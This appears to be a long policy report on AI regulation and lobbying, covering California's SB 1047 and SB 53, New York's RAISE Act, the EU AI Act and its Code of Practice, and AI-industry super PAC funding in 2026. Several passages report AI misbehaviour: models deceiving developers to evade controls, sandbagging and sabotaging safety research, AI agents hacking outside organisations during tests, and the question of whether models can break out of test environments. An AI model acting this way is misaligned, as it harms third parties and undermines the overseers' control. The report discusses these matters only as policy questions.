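Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto of SB 1047 to the technology industry's objections. Newsom does not mention the companies' letters in his veto message, though he does stress the need to protect innovation. He also objected that the bill overlooked small, dangerous models, yet he later signed SB 53, which has the same gap. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue.

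### How SB 53 became a disclosure law

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and governments check the claims. Senator Scott Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill. In July he rewrote it along these lines and announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

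Legislators then cut the bill back. The July version still provided for independent audits from 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million, and a power for the Attorney General to update which developers the law covered. The final version dropped the audits and the Attorney General's power, and lowered the maximum fine to $1 million. The legislature also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, made companies' assessments of internal models confidential, and limited most incident reports to events in which someone is harmed. It broadened the bill in one respect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the July bill as covering risks of more than 100 deaths, and the final law covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

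The committee's September analysis states that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because the stated reason comes from the legislature and the successive drafts show exactly what changed. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reported that industry lobbying had weakened the law. But the analysis does not identify which company or association asked for each cut. It also does not show regulatory capture, which would require the narrower law to leave the public worse off.

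Trade associations did most of the open lobbying against SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a much narrower provision that lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

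Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, a few days after the last major cuts. It said it would prefer a federal law but that AI development would not wait for Washington to agree on one, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It also praised the bill for requiring disclosure rather than prescribing technical methods.

### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

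A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company handles ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

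Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller companies need to include only basic facts, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

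Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

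| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; publish a summary of the risk assessment |
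| Shutdown | Must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Disclose the extent of any outside evaluation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Updating the threshold | A state agency could change it | A state department recommends changes to the legislature |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

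Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a company's precautions were inadequate even if the company had followed its own plan. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can penalise a company for publishing nothing, making misleading statements about its risks or breaking its own framework, but not for having a weak framework. The phrase "due care" appears in SB 53 only in a statement of the legislature's intent, which creates no duty.

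SB 53 still does more than require publication, because it makes a company's own promises enforceable. But it lacks SB 1047's requirement that safety protocols be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. This omission became important within weeks of SB 53 taking effect.

### The first complaint and the first year

Companies could meet much of what SB 53 requires with documents they already published. OpenAI relied on its existing safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and a system card for each model, while Anthropic released a separate compliance framework in December 2025.

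In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. Its safety framework requires special safeguards to keep such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented these safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because a company can satisfy SB 53 by adopting a safety plan of its choice and being honest about it.

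OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it intended to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods. It had tried to clarify this in the system card released with the model.

OpenAI's answer may well be correct, and a company should be able to clear up a badly written sentence. But if the law lets a developer decide what its own rule means on the day it releases a model, the rule may not constrain the release much. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording beforehand. A court might also have to decide whether the clarification was a material change to the framework, which would require OpenAI to publish a justification. Over time, SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because precise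 promises are easier to break.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It does not appear to have brought any public case under SB 53 by autumn 2026. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so the complaint goes no further unless the office pursues it. Fortune noted that fines could run into millions of dollars, but that would take several violations. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue, and a far smaller share of OpenAI's.

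The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a harder test of the incident rules. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are death or bodily injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's parameters or by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in property damage would therefore count only if it involved that kind of deception.

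SB 1047's broader definition covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would have fitted this definition much more easily.

Fifteen states later demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If OpenAI did file a report in California, the public may not learn of it, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

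*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step. It favours a law that produces evidence for later decisions, because regulating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. It also concludes that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that might fully automate AI research.

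Some of the report's contributors have a stake in the subject, though this doesn't make its assessment wrong. Cuéllar, one of its authors, co-led the group that proposed "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who sat on its advisory group, now works at OpenAI, and another author has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Their careers show how few people have the relevant expertise and how easily they move between the companies, the state and its advisory bodies.

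So far, SB 53 has relied more on trusting companies than on verification. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see unredacted safety protocols and audit reports on request. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security details. They must keep the full versions for five years, but the law sets up no routine inspection of them.

### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

Newsom's signing statement described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to FPF's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores. The version it passed barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required incident reports within 72 hours, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

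Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. They dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and added an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended version and continued to call for a federal law.

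Industry groups campaigned against the Act before Hochul signed it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that an industry-linked super PAC spent $118,350 in one week opposing Bores's run for Congress, and that news of Hochul's plan to weaken the Act came shortly after the advertisements began. The timing is weak evidence that the advertisements swayed Hochul, because they targeted Bores. She may instead have been responding to private lobbying, or may have wanted New York's rules to match California's.

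Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI considers this the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from 2028, a kind of check that California's legislators had removed. Wiener had predicted in February that audits could return in California too, under its next governor.

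In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed two more California bills on outside checks of AI. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI systems, and would have given developers of certified systems a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required auditors of AI systems to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

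### What company support is worth

Companies may support these laws because they accept real duties, or because they prefer light duties and want the question settled before a legislature passes stricter ones. The texts of the laws give some support to both explanations.

Anthropic's position on SB 1047 is the best evidence that a company would accept real duties. After the August amendments, the bill still contained a duty of care, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and yearly audits. A company could not have come close to meeting these requirements just by publishing its existing policies. Amodei still told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having, but his support was hesitant and came after legislators had removed provisions that Anthropic disliked.

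OpenAI's record fits a preference for light rules better than an objection only to states making the rules. It opposed SB 1047, arguing that frontier AI was a federal matter, sought a way to satisfy SB 53 through commitments made elsewhere, and welcomed New York's law once it resembled California's. An objection only to state rulemaking should have applied to New York as well. OpenAI could answer that circumstances had changed, since Congress had failed to act and similar laws in several states were better than a patchwork of different ones.

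SB 53 contains a finding that the major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that complying would add little burden. A company can also lower its standards, as long as it publishes the new framework and explains the change. But the ban on misleading statements and the duty to follow a published framework create legal risks that the companies did not face before 2026. Someone can also sincerely prefer light rules, for instance because they think testing methods are too immature to support a duty of care.

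The laws fit less well with George Stigler's idea that established firms seek rules to keep out newcomers. SB 53 puts its main duties on the richest developers, and legislators raised the revenue threshold, so the law requires less of smaller rivals.

The consequences of accepting a light law also depend on whether it stays a state law. Wiener has said that SB 53 would make a good national standard. ARI disagrees in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), mainly because California can amend its laws every year, while Congress may take years to change one even when most members agree. ARI wants any federal version to let an agency update which developers it covers and what they must report. Without that power, a federal law that copied SB 53 and preempted the states could keep today's duties unchanged and prevent Illinois from requiring audits.

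Audits are a better test of company support than another publishing requirement, because an outsider might find something the company would rather not disclose. Their value depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what standard applies. An auditor who only checked whether a company followed its own framework might have found no violation in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, because OpenAI could have pointed to its own reading of an ambiguous sentence. Weak reviews would matter even more under the original SB 813, because a developer that passed one could use the certificate as a defence in court against people its model had harmed.

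## Lobbying on the EU AI Act and what the Act makes developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, inspect frontier models, a power that California's SB 53 does not give regulators. The Commission can demand a developer's internal documents, test a model and order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. The Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. By then companies had been lobbying on those rules for about four years.

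Some of this lobbying is unusually well documented because EU law lets the public request the Commission's meeting records and the papers companies send it. Unlike US lobbying reports, these documents can show what a company asked for. *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) cites a study by two campaign groups that put the technology industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025, 55% more than in 2021. That total covers lobbying on every subject, not just AI.

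### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, regulated AI systems mainly by their use. Systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring or grading exams counted as "high-risk" and had to meet strict requirements. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme easily, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. In 2022 legislators considered classifying such models as high-risk regardless of their use.

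OpenAI opposed this. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September, two months before it released ChatGPT, the company sent a seven-page white paper to the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom of information request, and *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) compared it with the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use.

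OpenAI got most of what it asked for. The final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Legislators dropped an amendment that would have covered any system whose text or images people might mistake for human work, and relied on labelling instead, as OpenAI had recommended. The company also wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to review, and the Act exempts many systems that do not materially influence a decision. Finally, OpenAI asked to make safety updates without waiting for officials to assess them, and the Act requires no official approval before a developer releases or updates a general-purpose model.

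Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". The text did match OpenAI's requests, but this doesn't prove that the white paper changed it, since larger companies were making the same argument and the argument had some merit. OpenAI said it wrote the paper at policymakers' request. The text Perrigo examined was only Parliament's negotiating position. It already contained separate duties for developers of "foundation models", a category OpenAI said it supported, and the final law made the duties for developers of the most capable models stricter.

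Critics also accused OpenAI of hypocrisy, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. In May 2023 he told the US Congress that an agency should license the most powerful systems, then told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning. Supporting licences for a few powerful models is consistent with opposing strict rules for every use of GPT-3. But an official who attended the 2022 meeting said OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like.

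### Mistral and the governments that backed self-regulation

In November 2023, with negotiations on the Act almost finished, the governments of France, Germany and Italy made the next attempt to lighten the rules. They proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral, a French developer founded that year, had argued that the Act should regulate products rather than the models underneath them. Cédric O, formerly France's minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral and held shares in it. Birhane and colleagues cite him as an example of the revolving door between government and industry.

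The governments had an economic reason to agree with Mistral, since binding duties might burden Europe's few developers just as they were trying to catch up with American ones. Opponents of self-regulation argued that a flaw in a model can spread to every product built on it, and that a small company buying access to the model usually can't find or fix the flaw.

Negotiators rejected self-regulation that December. The Act put binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers can still follow an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

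Legislators also had to decide which models posed systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Computing power is easy to measure before release but is a poor guide to what a model can do, so the Act lets developers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate smaller models. The Commission can also update the threshold without a new law. These powers partly answer Newsom's objection that SB 1047 did not cover small, dangerous models.

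The Act's exemption for open models is narrower than their developers might have liked. A developer that publishes a model's parameters under an open licence may not have to prepare the usual technical documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk do not get the documentation exemption (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

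In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its best model without publishing the parameters. These decisions weakened the claim that lighter rules would protect an independent European company building open models, although a start-up may need a rich partner to compete.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states developers' duties in general terms, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and a Code of Practice was to supply the detail. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code, starting in September 2024. They produced three drafts, and about 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society commented on them. The Commission published the final Code on July 10, 2025, about two months late.

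Companies strongly disliked the second draft. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called it "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to mandatory outside risk assessments, which it says would cause bottlenecks and expose trade secrets, and to performance indicators, which it says might distract staff from real safety work. It also objects to checks on the copyright status of datasets acquired from others, and to disclosing exact parameter counts and energy use.

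The paper claimed that many of these demands went beyond the Act. This was right about outside assessment, because the Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but does not require outsiders to do it. It was wrong about some of the disclosures, because the Act itself requires developers to document a model's number of parameters, its energy consumption, and how they obtained and selected its training data. On these points the industry was trying to reopen a question that legislators had settled, as it accused the drafters of doing.

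The final Code accommodated several of the objections. It contains no performance indicators and no duty to investigate the copyright status of datasets acquired from others. It requires independent outside evaluations of models with systemic risk, but a developer can skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is reasonable while few qualified evaluators exist, but it gives developers little reason to help increase their number.

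Protection against discrimination also became weaker. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks every signatory had to assess, and the third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider. Birhane and colleagues say human rights protections were diluted at each stage until they were optional. The final Code still tells developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but it requires a full assessment in every case for only four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

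OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code, though Google warned that it could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is consistent with Musk's earlier support for SB 1047. It called the copyright chapter overreach and said the rest of the Code would harm innovation.

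Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has also said they can expect more requests for information. Meta therefore accepted closer scrutiny in exchange for not committing to the Code's methods.

### Who had access to the drafters

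Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed people involved in writing the EU AI Code of Practice and analysed lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages", including more access to the drafting process than other participants (Euronews, 2025). The groups also complained to the European Ombudsman that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

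The Commission had practical reasons to talk to developers more. Only a few companies build these models, and they know which tests are feasible and what each would cost. The Code was also voluntary, so it would have achieved little if the main developers had refused to sign. But their ability to refuse gave them bargaining power that civil society groups lacked, and because they met privately with officials late in the process, other participants could not respond to what they said. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, so companies were not the only source of pressure to soften it.

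### The 2026 Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments intended to simplify the Act. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery by a year, to August 2, 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, effective December 2, 2026.

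Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to simplify the Act. The Commission's proposal tied the delay to missing technical standards, which set out how companies can meet the high-risk requirements. Both accounts could be true, since companies cannot follow standards that do not exist. But Birhane and colleagues also cite investigations that found the technology industry had outsized influence over how such standards are written, so the industry may have contributed to the lack of standards that justified the delay.

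The Omnibus gave frontier developers less relief than it gave companies selling high-risk systems. It did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, notes that it did not roll back any rules already in force. The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's remit to products that a developer builds on its own model.

### What developers must disclose

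The Act requires developers to disclose different information to regulators, business customers and the public. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

| Information | Which developers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including parameters, training data and energy use | All, except those of qualifying open models | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
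| The model's capabilities and limits | All, except those of qualifying open models | Companies that build products on the model |
| Copyright policy | All | No duty to publish it |
| Summary of training content | All | The public |
| Notice that a model has reached or will reach the computing threshold | Those with systemic-risk models | The Commission |
| Risk assessments and test results | Those with systemic-risk models | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
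| Serious incidents | Those with systemic-risk models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Developers that signed the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. The Code asks them to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and lets them remove commercially sensitive information. California's SB 53 requires publication but no routine inspection. The public may therefore learn more about a model from what California requires, even though EU regulators can learn more than California's.

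Secrecy has some justification. A detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them, and according to the industry paper, disclosure could expose trade secrets. But the public can't see the full risk assessments, the incident reports or the companies' answers to the AI Office, so it has little basis for judging whether the regulator is doing its job.

### How the Commission has used its powers

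The AI Office can require documents and information, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and request access to its source code. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can order safeguards or have the model withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

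So far, the AI Office has relied mainly on talks with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers only when these are not enough. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Mätzler's date is probably more accurate because he represents model developers and saw the process firsthand.

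According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues. Arab48 reported that the recipients included Chinese companies. A request is a preliminary step and does not mean a company broke the law.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. Drawing on that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed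 that the office had sent requests about these subjects but did not name the companies. Among other things, the office wanted to know whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

The investigation depends on a disputed exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected during testing. A Commission spokesman replied that the Act applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported. The Commission's reading fits better with the Act's inclusion of loss of control among the risks to assess, but it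 is harder to reconcile with the exemption's wording. Whether the Act applies may also differ between companies, because the exemption looks much weaker if the model being tested was already on sale.

Even with a favourable ruling, the AI Office might struggle to check what developers tell it. It had about 125 staff in autumn 2026, and its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

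The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the United States imposed export controls, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access to its models, but it can't overrule an American export order.

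## Super PACs in the 2026 US elections

AI companies and their executives also fund two rival networks of super PACs and nonprofits that spent money to influence the 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future, funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants a single, light national framework to replace stricter state laws. Public First wants stricter rules, and its nonprofit has received $40 million from Anthropic.

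### The two networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC network modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, started in August 2025. Transformer reported that one of its two strategists, Josh Vlasto, has been a spokesperson for Fairshake. A lead committee collects the money and passes it to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, this lets the network back friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those who favour stronger oversight. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October for candidates who support data centres.

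The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI. It opposes state AI laws and has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would preempt them, according to Common Dreams.

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and a bipartisan one called Public First. The network wants developers to disclose more about their models and supports tighter export controls on chips. It opposes preemption unless Congress first passes stronger safeguards.

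### From donor to advertisement

Federal Election Commission (FEC) records make some of this money easy to follow. On February 11, 2026, Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to the group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). On February 24, Leading the Future gave $5 million to Think Big. On March 16, Think Big reported spending $256,692 and $83,799 against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, as Transformer's *All Activity* shows. Nobody can trace a particular donor's money to a particular advertisement, because Think Big already had money from an earlier transfer, but voters could find out who was funding the group.

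Super PAC spending can usually be traced only as far as an advertising firm. For example, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported paying Bryson Gillette, a consultancy, $57,720 for a "digital buy" supporting Brian Poindexter, a House candidate in Ohio. The form does not include the advertisement. A complaint alleges that Think Big and American Mission hid which firms they used by sending more than 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence.

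The headline totals are less reliable than the filings. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS (2026) explained that this figure included the group's nonprofits. The main committee's filing for 2025 showed $50.3 million. Some later reports treated the full $125 million as super PAC money from named donors.

| Organisation | Reported funds | Main sources |
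|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.5 million by March 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million |
| Build American AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, apart from Leading the Future |
| Public First Action | More than $80 million by June 2026, by its own account | Anthropic, $40 million by July; other donors mostly undisclosed |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.7 million by September 2026 | Public First Action, $15.4 million |
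| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.4 million by September 2026 | Public First Action, $7.9 million |
| Public First (super PAC) | $4.9 million by September 2026 | Individuals, $3.9 million; Public First Action, $1 million |

Company money and personal money are hard to separate in Leading the Future's case. The $25 million gift in February came from a company, but the filing attributes half of it to each of the company's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, so Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) lists the two men as the donors. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife each gave $12.5 million in a "personal capacity" in September 2025, and OpenAI has said it is staying out of the midterms. These gifts do differ from company money, because OpenAI's board did not have to approve them and its shareholders did not pay for them, but a candidate facing Leading the Future's advertisements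 would still have good reason to think that OpenAI's president wanted her to lose.

The AI search company Perplexity appears among the donors as Perplex AI, a separate entity that gave $100,000. Perplexity is a federal contractor, and federal contractors may not spend on elections.

### Whether Public First's money came from Anthropic or its founders

Press accounts differ on who funds Public First. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit describes it as funded by Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei and other safety advocates, while Citation Needed's *Public First* says the money comes mainly from Anthropic itself. The records show that the largest known gifts to the network came from the company but went to the nonprofit. Anthropic does not appear in the published donor lists of any of the three super PACs.

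In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. On May 4, Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it on campaigns. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) confirmed that this was personal money.

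Amodei is the only Anthropic founder on the super PACs' lists of top donors, but several of the company's employees also gave large sums. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists eight individual donors for the second quarter of 2026, six of them from Anthropic. The six gave $3.15 million of the $3.41 million raised. Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900, slightly less than Amodei, the company's chief executive. An engineer at Google DeepMind gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000.

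Most of the election money has no named donor. By the end of September, Public First Action had passed about $24.3 million to the three super PACs, according to the donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and *Public First* (2026). That was roughly four-fifths of what the three raised from outside their own group. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's terms, all of the $24.3 million came from donors other than Anthropic. Those donors could include Anthropic's founders, and Public First Action declined to discuss who its donors are.

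Despite its condition, Anthropic's gift could also have increased what Public First Action had left for campaigns, even if Anthropic wanted only to fund education. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from ordinary donors and plans to spend half on elections and half on education. If a company then gives $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can spend all of the ordinary donors' money on elections without breaking any promise.

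Scripps News (2026) reported that Anthropic gave half of Public First Action's $80 million, but that share is probably too high. The group announced that total on June 30, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's second gift brought its share to about 40% of a new total of at least $100 million.

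Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called this arrangement ironic, because Public First Action lists transparency as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future, by contrast, named the donors to its super PACs and did not fund them through a nonprofit. AI transparency is meant to reveal dangerous models and donor transparency to prevent corruption, but in both cases an organisation is asking the public to trust it on a matter that disclosure could settle. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard".

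Leading the Future's disclosure record worsened late in the campaign. Building the Future began advertising only three weeks before the election. On December 1, Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) showed $2.51 million in spending and no donors, because its donor data ended in September. The FEC questioned whether Jobs and Democracy PAC had filed some spending reports on time in April and May, and the PAC promised new procedures in its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026).

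### Meta, Musk and the crypto industry

Meta set up its own committees with company money. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists four. Forge the Future worked on state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow worked on races in Illinois. American Tech Excellence held $45 million and META California held $20 million, but neither was active when the tracker was compiled around late June. Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million by then. State legislatures have passed most of the American laws on frontier AI, so money for state races could matter more to Meta than another seat in Congress. A large unspent balance can also be a warning to state lawmakers, although the tracker doesn't show that Meta intended it as one.

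Anthropic also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that employees fund it voluntarily and can each give up to $5,000 a year. It is therefore a minor source of political money compared with the super PACs.

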